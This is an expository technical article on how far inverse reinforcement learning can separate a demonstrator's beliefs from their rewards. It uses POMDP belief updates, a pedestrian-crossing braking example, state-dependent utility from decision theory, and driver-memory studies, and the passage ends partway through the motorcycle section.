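# What a Demonstrator's Observation Record Leaves Unknown About Their Beliefs and Rewards

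## From a record of observations to a belief and a choice

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward from observed behaviour. The reward is a numerical description of how good or bad each outcome or action is for the person acting, called the demonstrator. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Engineers use IRL when they can show a machine what they want more easily than they can write it down, and researchers use it to work out what doctors, drivers or consumers were aiming at. Inferring the reward is difficult because people's behaviour depends on what they believe as well as what they want.

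A driver looks straight at a pedestrian standing at the kerb and does not brake. The driver may not care much about hitting people, may care a great deal but not have expected this pedestrian to step out, or may have looked back at the traffic light and forgotten the pedestrian two seconds later. A gaze tracker would record the same look in all three cases.

IRL has included the demonstrator's sensory inputs from the start. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Choi and Kim, 2011) quotes Stuart Russell's original 1998 formulation, in which the task is to find the reward an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour, measurements of its sensory inputs and a model of its physical environment. The agent's beliefs are not given, so an analyst has to infer them from the sensory inputs without being told how the agent formed them.

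### The belief rule

The usual starting point is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. In this model, the agent can see which state it is in. Choi and Kim consider this assumption often too strong in practice.

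A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) drops that assumption. The agent now receives observations that depend on the state only probabilistically, and it starts from a distribution $b_0$ over the possible states. It acts on a belief $b$, meaning the probabilities it assigns to those states at the moment of choosing. After taking action $a$ and receiving observation $z$, it updates the belief to

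$$b'(s') \;\propto\; O(s',a,z)\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s),$$

where $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $O(s',a,z)$ is the probability of observing $z$ on arrival. In words: push the old belief forward through the dynamics, multiply each state's probability by how strongly that state predicts the new observation, and rescale so that everything sums to 1.

A standard test problem called Tiger, which Choi and Kim use, shows the update at work. An agent stands before two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. It can pay a small cost to listen, and what it hears points to the correct door with probability 0.85. Starting from even chances, one growl from the left brings the belief in "tiger on the left" to 0.85. A second growl from the left brings it to about 0.97. (An agent that had lost track of the first growl would be at 0.85 on exactly the same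 record.)

So the chain from senses to action has two links. Write $h$ for the observation record, the full sequence of what reached the demonstrator's senses, along with the demonstrator's own past actions. Then

$$b = f(h), \qquad a \in \arg\max_{a'} Q_{R,f}(b,a').$$

Here $f$ is the belief rule, which maps a record to a belief. $Q_{R,f}(b,a')$ is the total discounted reward $R$ that the demonstrator expects from taking action $a'$ now and choosing well afterwards. It depends on $f$ because the demonstrator plans ahead with the same model of the world they used to form the belief.

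In the textbook POMDP, $f$ starts at $b_0$ and applies the update once per observation. This involves several assumptions about the demonstrator's psychology. The prior $b_0$ is the demonstrator's belief before the record begins, $T$ and $O$ are their model of the world, the update formula is how they draw inferences, and feeding each belief intact into the next update assumes perfect memory. A real person could depart from the textbook on any of these.

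IRL methods for POMDPs have mostly assumed $f$. Choi and Kim reconstruct the demonstrator's beliefs by running the update over the recorded observations and actions, with $T$ and $O$ assumed known. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes their method as needing the prior belief as well as the sequence of observations and actions, so the sequence alone is not enough. *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (2023) likewise starts from belief trajectories that are either given or constructed by Bayesian updating. Such assumptions are reasonable if the demonstrator is a robot running a known filter, but for a human driver they are guesses.

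One alternative is to treat the belief as unknown and estimate it. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) treats beliefs as hidden variables even when both observations and actions are available. Its model infers beliefs from the two together, because an action is extra evidence about the belief behind it. This is awkward for IRL because the action is also the evidence about the reward, so methods that fit the belief and the reward at once have to divide that evidence between them.

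### What a complete record contains

Four things are easy to confuse in the driver's case. The pedestrian was in view, which a camera on the car can show. The driver fixated on the pedestrian, which a gaze tracker can show. The driver perceived the pedestrian, which is harder to establish because people sometimes look at a thing without noticing it. And the driver believed something about the pedestrian, for instance that there was a 2% chance that the pedestrian would step into the road.

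Even an error-free record of a demonstrator's view, fixations and perceptions would leave their beliefs unknown. No existing instrument produces such a record, but assuming one lets us isolate what remains unknown once the sensory data are complete.

Missing observations, where the demonstrator saw something that the dataset lacks, are a different problem. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Treatment A is best for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure, and Treatment B is best for the rest, who have high blood pressure. Every doctor checks blood pressure and chooses correctly. If the dataset omits blood pressure, patients with identical records receive different treatments, and no policy that depends only on the recorded variables can match both choices. Conventional IRL might then assign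 Treatment B the higher reward and classify 25% of the doctors as acting suboptimally.

The same data would fit equally well if the doctors were excellent and the spreadsheet was incomplete. The choice between the two readings depends on whether one trusts the data collection or the doctors, and Benac and colleagues trust the doctors. Their algorithm fits a single shared reward to the recorded data, holds that reward fixed, and then looks for the smallest patient-by-patient adjustments that would make the remaining choices look near-optimal. The size of those adjustments indicates how much information may be missing, but not what that information was.

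Restoring the blood pressure column solves this puzzle. But suppose one doctor gives Treatment B to a patient whose recorded pressure is low. The doctor may distrust the reading after a week of faulty ones, or may mind the side effects of Treatment A more than colleagues do. The completed dataset is the same either way. A complete observation record fixes only the learner's incomplete view of the demonstrations, which *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) treats separately from an expert's incomplete view of the world.

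### The ambiguity that exists even with known beliefs

IRL leaves rewards ambiguous even when the demonstrator's beliefs are known, and this ambiguity has to be set aside before measuring what unknown beliefs add. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change how a perfect optimiser behaves. The scale does affect a demonstrator who makes random errors, but *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of travel behaviour, points out that a rescaled reward can still predict the same observations if the assumed amount of noise changes to match.

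Potential shaping is less obvious. Pick any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state (zero for terminal states), and replace the reward by

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Add up the extra terms along any path, discounting as you go, and they cancel in pairs until only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left, where $s_0$ is the state the path started from. The demonstrator's actions cannot change the starting state, so they cannot change this leftover, and the ranking of actions stays put. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove how far this goes in fully observed environments. For a demonstrator who chooses better actions more often according to a standard noise formula, with a known noise level, even the complete policy determines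 the reward only up to potential shaping and reshuffles of reward among possible next states that keep the expected reward the same. More data doesn't help. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) makes the same point about shaping, for rewards that depend on the state and action: it survives however rich the dataset is.

There is also a cruder ambiguity, because changing the rewards does not always change behaviour. In Tiger the true rewards are −1 for listening, +10 for the prize and −100 for the tiger. Choi and Kim show that cutting the prize from 10 to 5.68 leaves the optimal policy unchanged. This is probably because an agent following that policy reaches only five distinct beliefs, so the point at which opening a door becomes worthwhile can shift a little without crossing any of them. But a reward function that is numerically closer to the true one, but gives +3.05 for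 listening, produces a different policy. Comparing rewards number by number is therefore a bad way to judge whether IRL has got the right answer.

These results hold when the demonstrator's beliefs are fully known, and they carry over to unknown beliefs. In each possible starting state, the leftover term $-\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for every action, so it does not affect the comparison between actions, whatever probabilities the demonstrator assigns to those states. Rescaling does not affect the comparison either. These familiar equivalences therefore apply under every belief rule, so they can be subtracted.

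### Residual ambiguity

Let $\pi(h)$ be the action that the demonstrator takes after record $h$, and suppose that the analyst knows $\pi(h)$ for every $h$, as if data were unlimited. For any candidate belief rule $f$, collect the rewards that would make this behaviour optimal:

$$\mathcal{R}(f) = \{\,R : \pi(h) \text{ maximises } Q_{R,f}(f(h),\cdot) \text{ for every } h\,\}.$$

Write $f^*$ for the rule the demonstrator really uses, and $F$ for the set of rules that the analyst considers admissible, with $f^*$ among them. The residual ambiguity is then

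$$\Big(\bigcup_{f\in F}\mathcal{R}(f)\Big)\setminus \mathcal{R}(f^*).$$

That is, the set contains every reward that fits the behaviour under some admissible belief rule but not under the true rule. It excludes rescaled and shaped copies of the true reward, because they are already in $\mathcal{R}(f^*)$. It also excludes the reward that is zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour optimal and is a recurring problem in IRL.

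The residual ambiguity depends heavily on $F$, and is empty if $F$ contains only the correct rule. The usual way to arrange this is to assume what economists call "rational expectations", which means that people's subjective probabilities equal the real ones. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this a strong identifying assumption, where "identifying" means that it helps the data to fix the answer uniquely. They also show that some such assumption is needed, because behaviour is a function of the discount factor, the reward and the demonstrator's beliefs about what actions lead to, and this function can't be inverted. By their count, a problem with ten states and two actions has 211 unknowns, but the policy supplies only 10 numbers. That is the count even when the current state is fully visible, so that the only beliefs in question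 concern what happens next.

Researchers can assume beliefs to infer rewards, or assume rewards to infer beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues (2025), who treat the server's reward as known (1 for winning the game, 0 otherwise) and, with some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, recover what servers believe about their chances. But in most settings where people want to use IRL, the reward is unknown.

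If the analyst commits to a wrong rule $f$, IRL returns rewards from $\mathcal{R}(f)$ that can still fit the behaviour perfectly. The error in the beliefs then becomes an error in the reward. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* describes a similar problem in which the learned reward can absorb the traveller's beliefs and constraints when a model omits relevant states.

### The crossing example

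A small example lets us calculate how much ambiguity remains. A driver approaches a pedestrian who will either cross or stay put, and the driver either brakes or carries on. Braking for a pedestrian who stays put incurs a loss of $c$, from the lost time and the annoyed driver behind. Failing to brake for one who crosses incurs a loss of $L$. The other two outcomes incur no loss.

If the driver believes that the pedestrian will cross with probability $p$, braking has an expected cost of $(1-p)c$ and carrying on has an expected cost of $pL$. So the driver brakes when

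$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{c}{L}.$$

The left-hand side is the odds the driver gives to the pedestrian crossing. The quantity to infer is the cost ratio $L/c$, which is how many times worse it is to fail to brake for a pedestrian than to brake needlessly. A driver with a ratio of 20 brakes once the odds pass 1 to 20, a probability of just under 5%.

Two ordinary equivalences apply here. Doubling both $c$ and $L$ doesn't change the driver's choices. Adding the same amount to both outcomes in which the pedestrian crosses doesn't change them either, because the driver can't affect whether the pedestrian crosses. This is why setting two of the four costs to zero was harmless. The one number left is the cost ratio, which anyone could calculate if they knew the driver's odds at the exact point where braking begins. Any remaining spread in the cost ratio is therefore entirely residual ambiguity.

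The record contains everything the driver perceived over many encounters, such as a turned head, a foot moving off the kerb or a quickening walk. The strength of these cues can be measured by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the cues are if the pedestrian is about to cross than if not. Suppose that cues of every strength occur, so that the coarseness of the Tiger problem does not arise, and that the driver begins to brake exactly when the likelihood ratio reaches 10.

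This threshold rule fully determines the behaviour. The driver from the opening, who looked and did not brake, was below the threshold. Either $c/L$ was high, because the driver cared little about the pedestrian relative to the delay, or the believed odds were low, because the driver expected no crossing or had forgotten the pedestrian. Unlike a rescaling of both costs, this difference can change how a car behaves. If a manufacturer puts the inferred cost ratio $L/c$ into a car that computes its own accurate odds, the car brakes once the odds reach 1 to 10 if the ratio is 10, or 1 to 200 if the ratio is 200.

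For a driver who updates correctly, the believed odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Setting them equal to $c/L$ at the point where braking begins gives

$$\frac{L}{c} = \frac{1}{10 \times \text{prior odds}}.$$

The record supplies the 10 but not the prior odds, and the formula fails for a driver who has forgotten some of the cues or gives them the wrong weight.

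## Prior beliefs and the stakes of an error

Take a driver who forgets nothing, reads every cue at its true strength and updates by Bayes' rule. The analyst then lacks only the prior. In logarithms, this driver's rule in the crossing example is to brake when

$$\log(\text{prior odds}) + \log(\text{likelihood ratio}) > \log\frac{c}{L}.$$

At the threshold of 10 the two sides are equal, so

$$\log(\text{prior odds}) + \log\frac{L}{c} = -\log 10.$$

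This is one equation with two unknowns. The behaviour determines only their sum, so a higher cost ratio can always offset lower prior odds.

| Prior probability of crossing | Driver's belief at the point of braking | Cost ratio $L/c$ | Likelihood ratio at which a car using this cost ratio brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 0.9 | 110 |
| 1% | 9.2% | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 99.9 | 1 |

The last column puts each cost ratio into the manufacturer's car from the previous section, in a place where 1% of pedestrians really do cross. Depending on which prior the analyst assumed, the car waits for overwhelming evidence or brakes on no evidence at all. (A car that simply copied the driver, braking whenever the likelihood ratio passed 10, would be fine on every row.)

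With a prior of 10%, the driver minds a needless stop slightly more than failing to brake for somebody in the road. Most analysts would reject that row because of what they know about people in general, even though this driver's braking fits it perfectly.

### The criterion in signal detection theory

Psychologists have a name for the threshold of 10. Signal detection theory describes an observer who has to decide whether a faint signal is present, such as a radar operator looking for an aircraft. It separates the observer's sensitivity, which is how well the evidence distinguishes signal from noise, from the observer's criterion, which is how strong the evidence must be before the observer says yes. For an observer who maximises expected value, the best criterion, expressed as a likelihood ratio, is

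$$\beta = \frac{P(\text{no signal})}{P(\text{signal})}\times\frac{\text{value of a correct rejection}+\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{value of a hit}+\text{cost of a miss}}.$$

In the crossing example, the two values are zero, a false alarm has loss $c$, and a miss has loss $L$. If $p$ is the prior probability of crossing, the formula becomes $\beta = \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{c}{L}$, which is the same as the braking rule.

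Laboratory researchers usually estimate the criterion from rates of hits and false alarms. An analyst with a complete observation record can do better by determining it directly from the cues. Neither method separates the influence of prior beliefs from that of the stakes of an error. A radiologist who recalls many patients may think cancer is common or may dread missing a case, and either would produce a low criterion. Experimenters address this by setting how often the signal appears and the penalty for each error, so they know both factors if participants believe what they are told. An analyst observing a driver on an ordinary street can't set either factor.

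### Why longer records do not help

The trade-off does not depend on there being only two states or two actions. Let the hidden state $s$ stay fixed while the demonstrator watches, and let the prior $p(s)$ be positive for every state, a condition called full support. Write $\ell(h\mid s)$ for the probability of the observations in record $h$ if the state is $s$. The record also contains the demonstrator's own past actions, but those depended only on earlier parts of the record, so they are no evidence about the state. After record $h$, the expected reward of action $a$ is

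$$V(h,a)=\frac{\sum_s p(s)\,\ell(h\mid s)\,R(s,a)}{Z(h)},\qquad Z(h)=\sum_s p(s)\,\ell(h\mid s).$$

Here $Z(h)$ is the number that makes the beliefs add up to 1. It is also the probability the demonstrator would have assigned to record $h$ in advance.

Now choose any other full-support prior $p'(s)$ and replace the reward by

$$R'(s,a)=R(s,a)\,\frac{p(s)}{p'(s)}.$$

Substitute both into the formula. In the numerator, each $p'(s)$ cancels against the $p'(s)$ in the new reward, which leaves the old numerator untouched. Only the denominator changes, to $Z'(h)=\sum_s p'(s)\,\ell(h\mid s)$, and so

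$$V'(h,a)=\frac{Z(h)}{Z'(h)}\,V(h,a).$$

The fraction in front is positive and the same for every action, so it does not change the ranking of actions after any record $h$.

The result also holds for a demonstrator who plans ahead, or who gives up some reward to get more information before committing. The substitution multiplies a plan's total reward in each state $s$ by $p(s)/p'(s)$ and the weight of that state by the inverse, so every plan's expected value stays the same.

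When the prior in the crossing example changes from 1% to 0.1%, the substitution multiplies $L$ by 10 and $c$ by 0.991. This raises the cost ratio from 9.9 to 99.9, as in the table.

Enough data swamps a driver's prior. After cues with a likelihood ratio of a million, a driver who started at 1% and one who started at 0.1% are both at least 99.9% sure that the pedestrian is about to cross. Both brake, but because they are nearly certain, this reveals only that they prefer braking when somebody is crossing. How much worse one error is than the other affects the choice only when the driver is in some doubt, and in those cases the prior still matters.

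The proof requires that the hidden state not change. If pedestrians change their minds while the driver watches, a reward that depends only on the current state cannot include the factor $p(s)/p'(s)$, which depends on the initial state. After a long enough wait, the driver's belief no longer depends on where it began, and the analyst could recover the cost ratio from choices made then. But the analyst would have to know how often the driver thinks pedestrians change their minds, which is much the same kind of expectation as the one that was missing.

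### State-dependent utility

Economists encountered this problem, which they call state-dependent utility, when they tried to infer people's beliefs from the bets they accept. Those bets also depend on how much people value the winnings in each state of the world.

The running example in *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) is a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover within a year. Money is worth more to her if he recovers. Suppose she is indifferent about buying a policy that costs \$10,000 and pays \$100,000 if he stays paralysed. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovery. If a dollar is worth three times as much to her when he is well, she must think the chance is 75%. Her insurance decisions would be the same in both cases, so an insurer doesn't need to know which is right. Tsakas points out that the difference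 matters for predicting her other decisions, such as whether she will book a holiday for next summer.

Tsakas's general formula combines the substitution from the proof with the harmless changes described earlier, namely one common rescaling and a constant added to every outcome in a given state. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theorem was supposed to show how choices reveal probabilities, discussed this problem in letters with Robert Aumann. Tsakas quotes Savage's reply: "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it".

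Savage's theorem represents a person's choices with one probability distribution and one utility function that is the same in every state. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) tests whether choices therefore reveal beliefs, using a case that Aumann first sketched. Mr. Smith's wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. In Baccelli's version, Mr. Smith may be a surgeon himself, which would make his opinion worth having, and a decision theorist tries to learn it by letting him bet.

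Some of his possible reactions to her death would show up as violations of Savage's axioms. For example, if he would become more cautious with money as a widower, the outcome he appears to think more likely, judging by his bets, would change with the size of the stakes. The theorist would at least know from these violations that something was wrong.

Suppose a man thinks his wife's operation has an even chance of saving her, and he would enjoy any sum of money half as much if she died. His bets would satisfy all of Savage's axioms, but a theorist who inferred his beliefs from them would conclude that he puts her chance of survival at two thirds. If instead nothing would matter to him after her death, he would not give up a penny to win any amount in that event, and the theorist would conclude that he considers her death impossible. Similarly, a driver who never brakes, however plain the cues,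 may be certain that nobody will cross or may not care if somebody does. Baccelli concludes that when someone's choices do respond to what happens in an event, we can infer only that they give it a probability above zero.

So the usual solution is to assume that utility does not depend on the state. One difficulty is that someone has to decide what counts as "the same" in every state. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) adapts an example from Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane in which the states are two possible exchange rates. Suppose a euro will be worth either one dollar or two, and somebody is indifferent between winning a sum in dollars at the first rate and winning the same sum in dollars at the second. If the value of a dollar is constant, they consider the two rates equally likely. If the value of a euro is constant, the dollars are worth half as much at the second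 rate, so they must give the first rate a probability of one third. Utility is the same in every state on both readings, but the probabilities differ.

### Which assumptions about the reward help

An IRL analyst can sometimes defend the assumption that rewards don't depend on the hidden state. In the Tiger problem, suppose an agent starts from even chances and plays until it opens a door. The substitution lets the analyst claim instead that the agent began 90% sure that the tiger was on the left. This claim requires strange rewards. The reward for listening becomes −0.56 if the tiger is on the left and −5 if it is on the right, and the reward for meeting the tiger becomes −56 on the left and −500 on the right. An analyst who assumes that a tiger is equally bad behind either door can reject this claim.

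The crossing example has no such symmetry, since $L$ arises in one state and $c$ in the other. Even if an analyst assumes that each outcome always has the same value, they still can't learn how $L$ compares with $c$, because no outcome of known value occurs in both states.

Setting one action's reward to zero in every state, a common way to pin down a reward, does not help here. The substitution multiplies the reward of every action in a given state by the same factor, so a reward of zero stays zero. In the crossing example, setting "carry on" to zero leaves braking worth $+L$ if the pedestrian crosses and $-c$ if not, and the cost ratio is still unknown.

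The analyst can rule out the substitution by knowing the reward difference between two actions, $D(s)=R(s,a_1)-R(s,a_0)$, in every state, provided it is never zero. The substitution changes this difference to $D(s)\,p(s)/p'(s)$, which equals $D(s)$ only if $p'(s)=p(s)$. Knowing the differences up to a common multiplier is also enough. In that case $p'$ must be proportional to $p$, and since both sum to 1, they must be equal.

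The two doors in Tiger work this way. If the tiger is on the left, opening the right door instead of the left gains the prize and avoids the tiger, and if the tiger is on the right, the same choice does the reverse. The analyst needs to know only that the tiger is equally bad on both sides, not how bad it is. Suppose that an agent has to open a door at once and is indifferent between the two after hearing a single growl from the left. The growl has a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, in favour of the left. Since the agent's indifference means it now considers both sides equally likely, it must have started with a 15% belief that the tiger was on the left.

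This calculation works because the better door depends on where the tiger is. If one action were better than another in every state, the demonstrator would never switch between them, and the analyst could learn nothing about the prior from that pair alone. The crossing example has only one pair of actions, with differences of $+L$ and $-c$, and how those compare is what the analyst is trying to find out. The analyst needs another choice whose stakes are known in both states, which payments or side bets can sometimes provide.

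### Mistakes as evidence about the prior

The proof shows that the ranking of actions stays the same. If demonstrators sometimes choose the worse action, but less often when it is much worse, their choices also give information about how much worse it is.

The standard noise model is softmax, in which the probability of choosing action $a$ is proportional to $\exp(V(h,a)/\tau)$, where the temperature $\tau$ sets how random the choices are. The substitution multiplies every value after record $h$ by $Z(h)/Z'(h)$, which has the same effect on the choice probabilities as changing the temperature to $\tau Z'(h)/Z(h)$. The analyst could not distinguish the substitution from a temperature change if the temperature were free to vary from record to record. With a fixed temperature, the substitution changes the choice probabilities, and the analyst can in principle find the prior.

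We can see how much there is to find by comparing two drivers, both with a temperature of 1. The first has a prior of 1%, $c=1$ and $L=9.9$. The second has a prior of 0.1% and the substituted costs, $c=0.991$ and $L=99$.

| Likelihood ratio of the cues | Driver with a 1% prior brakes | Driver with a 0.1% prior brakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 30 | 82% | 87% |
| 100 | 98.9% | 99.97% |

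When the cues are strong, the driver with more at stake makes fewer mistakes. With enough data, an analyst who assumes softmax choice could tell these two drivers apart.

One reason to distrust it is that, at this temperature, both drivers would brake 27% of the time for a pedestrian they are certain will stay on the kerb, which no real driver does. Cutting the temperature to a quarter of its value lowers that figure to about 2%, but it also shrinks the largest gap between the two drivers' braking rates from about five percentage points to under three.

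The trace of the prior disappears under a different account of the noise. Suppose the driver always takes the action that seems better but misjudges the strength of the cues by some random percentage. The chance of braking then depends only on how far the true likelihood ratio is from 10. Both drivers have a threshold of 10, so they make the same mistakes at the same rates. The evidence about the prior came entirely from assuming that the chance of an error depends on its expected cost, and that this relationship never changes.

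### Using how often each signal occurs

The proof also took the likelihoods as known, and the ambiguity grows without that assumption. If a driver with a 1% prior starts braking at a true likelihood ratio of 10, their cost ratio is 9.9 if they read the cues correctly, but 4.95 if they take every cue to be twice as strong as it is. It is therefore surprising that *Bayesian Identification* (Lu, 2019) recovers both beliefs and state-dependent utilities from choices, in some cases without knowing the likelihoods.

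Lu's data are the frequencies of choices over many repetitions. The analyst needs them under two "informational treatments", one of which tells the person strictly more than the other. If the analyst knows how the signals depend on the state, one treatment is enough. UC Irvine's *Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities* (2016), the announcement of a talk by Lu on what appears to be an earlier version of the theory, lists two assumptions: the person is Bayesian, and signals change their beliefs but not their tastes. (For the driver, the second assumption means that seeing the pedestrian's face does not make the driver care more about hitting them.)

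The proof above satisfies both of these assumptions, yet it still cannot separate beliefs from utilities, so Lu's result must depend on a further assumption. Tsakas explains that separating them requires the probability that the person gives to each signal in advance, which Lu takes from the observed frequencies of choices. In the proof, this probability is $Z(h)$, the one quantity that the substitution changes and that rankings of actions cannot reveal. Lu's result therefore depends on assuming that signals arrive as often as the demonstrator's prior predicts.

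For example, the driver can tell for certain in clear weather whether a pedestrian will cross, but can tell nothing in thick fog. The driver brakes in 10% of clear-weather encounters. An analyst proposes that the driver's prior probability of a crossing is 1%, with the stakes of an error rescaled to match. This explains every individual choice in both kinds of weather. But a driver with a 1% prior would expect to see somebody crossing in 1% of clear-weather encounters, not the 10% that occurred. If the driver's expectations have to match the frequencies, the analyst must reject the proposal.

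Less extreme treatments follow the same logic. Before any signal arrives, a Bayesian's possible later beliefs must average to the prior, however informative the signals will be. With two states, replacing the prior shifts later beliefs more in the middle of the range than near 0 or 1. A more informative treatment produces more beliefs near 0 or 1, so if beliefs under both treatments averaged to the same prior before the replacement, they no longer do afterwards. Having one treatment that is strictly more informative therefore helps even if the analyst doesn't know the likelihoods.

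The method can misjudge a demonstrator whose expectations are wrong. Suppose a driver has just moved from a town where 1% of pedestrians step out to a city where 10% do. A strong cue, such as a foot leaving the kerb, comes before 80% of crossings and also occurs in 2% of the encounters where nobody crosses, so it should appear in 9.8% of encounters in the city. An analyst who counts it there and applies the known likelihoods will correctly infer that 10% of pedestrians cross. But the analyst will also assume that the driver expects 10%, when the driver still expects 1% and brakes once the likelihood ratio reaches 10. The method then returns a cost ratio of 0.9 instead of the true 9.9, which makes the driver seem to care much less about hitting pedestrians than they do.

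This is the rational expectations assumption from the previous section, applied to signals. It is most believable where people see many similar cases and learn the outcomes. Lu suggests hiring, loan approvals and medical advice as applications. Tsakas notes that the method lacks the data it needs when the event happens only once, as with the husband's illness or the next presidential election.

Checking the assumption brings back the original difficulty. *Random Choice and Private Information* (Lu, 2015) shows how to test whether people's beliefs are accurate by comparing their choices with what actually happened, but the test treats utility as the same in every state.

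### When the demonstrator has no single prior

The analysis so far assumes that the demonstrator assigns one probability to each state and maximises expected reward. Mononen (2025), in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, argues that the impossibility depends on this, and calls it a "knife-edge case".

A person may instead have only a range of probabilities in mind. In the best-known model of this, maxmin expected utility, they judge each option by its expected value under whichever probability in the range is worst for that option. Suppose a driver's range for the chance of a crossing runs from 1% to 2%. If the substitution multiplies that chance by ten, the range becomes 10% to 20%. The chance of no crossing then falls from 99% to 90% at one end, a factor of 0.91, and from 98% to 80% at the other, a factor of 0.82. The analyst can rescale the rewards in the no-crossing state to offset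 one factor or the other, but not both.

Mononen gives an extreme example in which choices reveal how utilities compare across states. Somebody buying health insurance considers every probability of injury from 0 to 1 possible. They judge each policy by whichever state, injured or healthy, would leave them worse off, so they buy just enough cover to be equally well off in both. From the amount they buy, the analyst can tell which payment when injured is worth as much to them as a given payment when healthy. The analyst could not learn this from someone with a single probability, because a low chance of injury with a large loss of utility would explain the purchase as well as a high chance with a small loss.

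The general theorem covers a broad family of such preferences. It requires "full-dimensional uncertainty", roughly meaning that the person is unsure about the relative likelihood of any two states. Then the range of probabilities is unique, and so are the utilities, apart from a common scale and constants that do not affect how strongly the person prefers one outcome to another within a state. If all the probability distributions in the range assign the same probability to an event, the old problem still applies to that event.

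Baccelli had already argued in 2019 that beliefs can be identified outside expected utility. Mononen thinks Baccelli's proof is wrong because the probabilities it relies on are not unique. The two agree that a single prior combined with expected utility cannot be identified. Baccelli also cautions that a range of probabilities inferred from choices may reflect how much the person dislikes uncertainty as well as what they believe. This caution applies to Mononen's result too.

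The theorem would be hard to apply to driving data because it assumes that the analyst knows the person's preferences among every possible combination of outcomes and lotteries across the states, while a driver at a crossing can only carry on or brake. A maxmin driver would have a range of probabilities that someone will cross, and would compare the loss from carrying on at the highest probability with the loss from braking at the lowest. The point at which this driver starts to brake would still give the analyst only one equation, now with three unknowns: the two ends of the range and the cost ratio.

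## Memory between looking and acting

Memory is the part of the belief rule that determines how much an earlier observation still counts when the demonstrator chooses an action. Suppose a driver at a junction looks left, looks right, checks the road ahead and pulls out. In textbook Bayesian updating, the look to the left counts as much when the driver pulls out as it did at first, but for a real driver it may count for less.

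A small change to Bayes' rule can represent this. Take a question with two possible answers, such as whether a pedestrian will cross, and let $\Lambda_i$ be the likelihood ratio of observation $i$. Multiply the logarithm of each ratio by a retention factor $m_i$ between 0 and 1:

$$\log(\text{odds when choosing}) = \log(\text{prior odds}) + \sum_i m_i \log \Lambda_i.$$

If every factor is 1, this is ordinary updating. If a factor is 0, the demonstrator chooses as though that observation had never happened. In the Tiger problem, an agent that hears two growls from the left and half forgets the first, with a factor of 0.5, assigns probability 0.93 to the tiger being on the left. That probability would be 0.97 if the agent remembered both growls perfectly and 0.85 if it forgot the first completely.

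A driver who forgets everything they saw falls back on their prior, so forgetting can make them more or less cautious. A driver who expects few pedestrians will relax after forgetting one they saw, while one who expects many will start to worry again after forgetting that the kerb was empty.

Observations can also lose value because the world has changed since they were made. A pedestrian who stood at the kerb ten seconds ago has probably moved, so a demonstrator who discounts that sighting is updating correctly. $\Lambda_i$ must therefore be the ratio that the sighting still justifies at the moment of choice, and $m_i$ covers only the further loss from forgetting.

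### Motorcycles that drivers could not report

More than a quarter of fatal motorcycle crashes in the UK involve another road user moving into the motorcyclist's path, typically at a junction, according to research cited in *The 'Saw but Forgot' error* (Robbins, Allen and colleagues, 2019). The usual explanation is that the driver looked but failed to see the motorcycle. Robbins and colleagues set out to study only how well drivers remember the positions of different kinds of vehicle, but they found that some drivers could not report a vehicle at all.

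In all three studies, the driver sat in a real car inside a projection dome and drove up to the same crossroads. On the critical trials, one vehicle approached from the left and another from the right, both at 30 mph and both with right of way. On some trials the screen suddenly went white, and the driver had to say which vehicles had been there and point to their positions with a laser pointer.

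| Study | Drivers tested | When the screen went white | Tests with a motorcycle | Motorcycles not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | On reaching the junction | 90 | 14 (16%) |
| 2 | 30 | On starting to pull out | 60 | 8 (13%) |
| 3 | 45 | On starting to pull out | 90 | 16 (18%) |

Drivers in the first study also failed to report four cars and two large vehicles, and they missed distant vehicles more often than near ones. Knowing that a test might come does not seem to have made them careless. Another 30 drivers did the same drives without tests and behaved much the same, except that they looked at things for slightly less time.

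A driver who intends to wait has little need to remember what is coming, so the second study tested drivers only when they had decided to go. The researchers estimated the distance at which each driver would pull out in front of an approaching vehicle half the time, which averaged about 85 metres. They then started vehicles from that distance and blanked the screen as the driver began to cross. Drivers missed eight motorcycles and one car.

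The eye trackers in those two studies could show only which side of the junction a driver was looking at. In the third study, drivers wore eye-tracking glasses that could show whether they had looked straight at the motorcycle. Of the 16 drivers who failed to report a motorcycle, five had never fixated on it and 11 had fixated on it for at least 60 milliseconds.

For each of those 11 drivers, Robbins and colleagues compared the trial on which the driver failed to report the motorcycle with another on which the same driver reported it. They found no significant difference in how often or how long the driver had looked at the motorcycle. But when drivers failed to report it, they had made an average of 1.55 large head movements between last looking at it and pulling out, compared with 0.64 when they reported it. The time between the last look and pulling out was also longer, at 2.2 seconds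 compared with 1.0.

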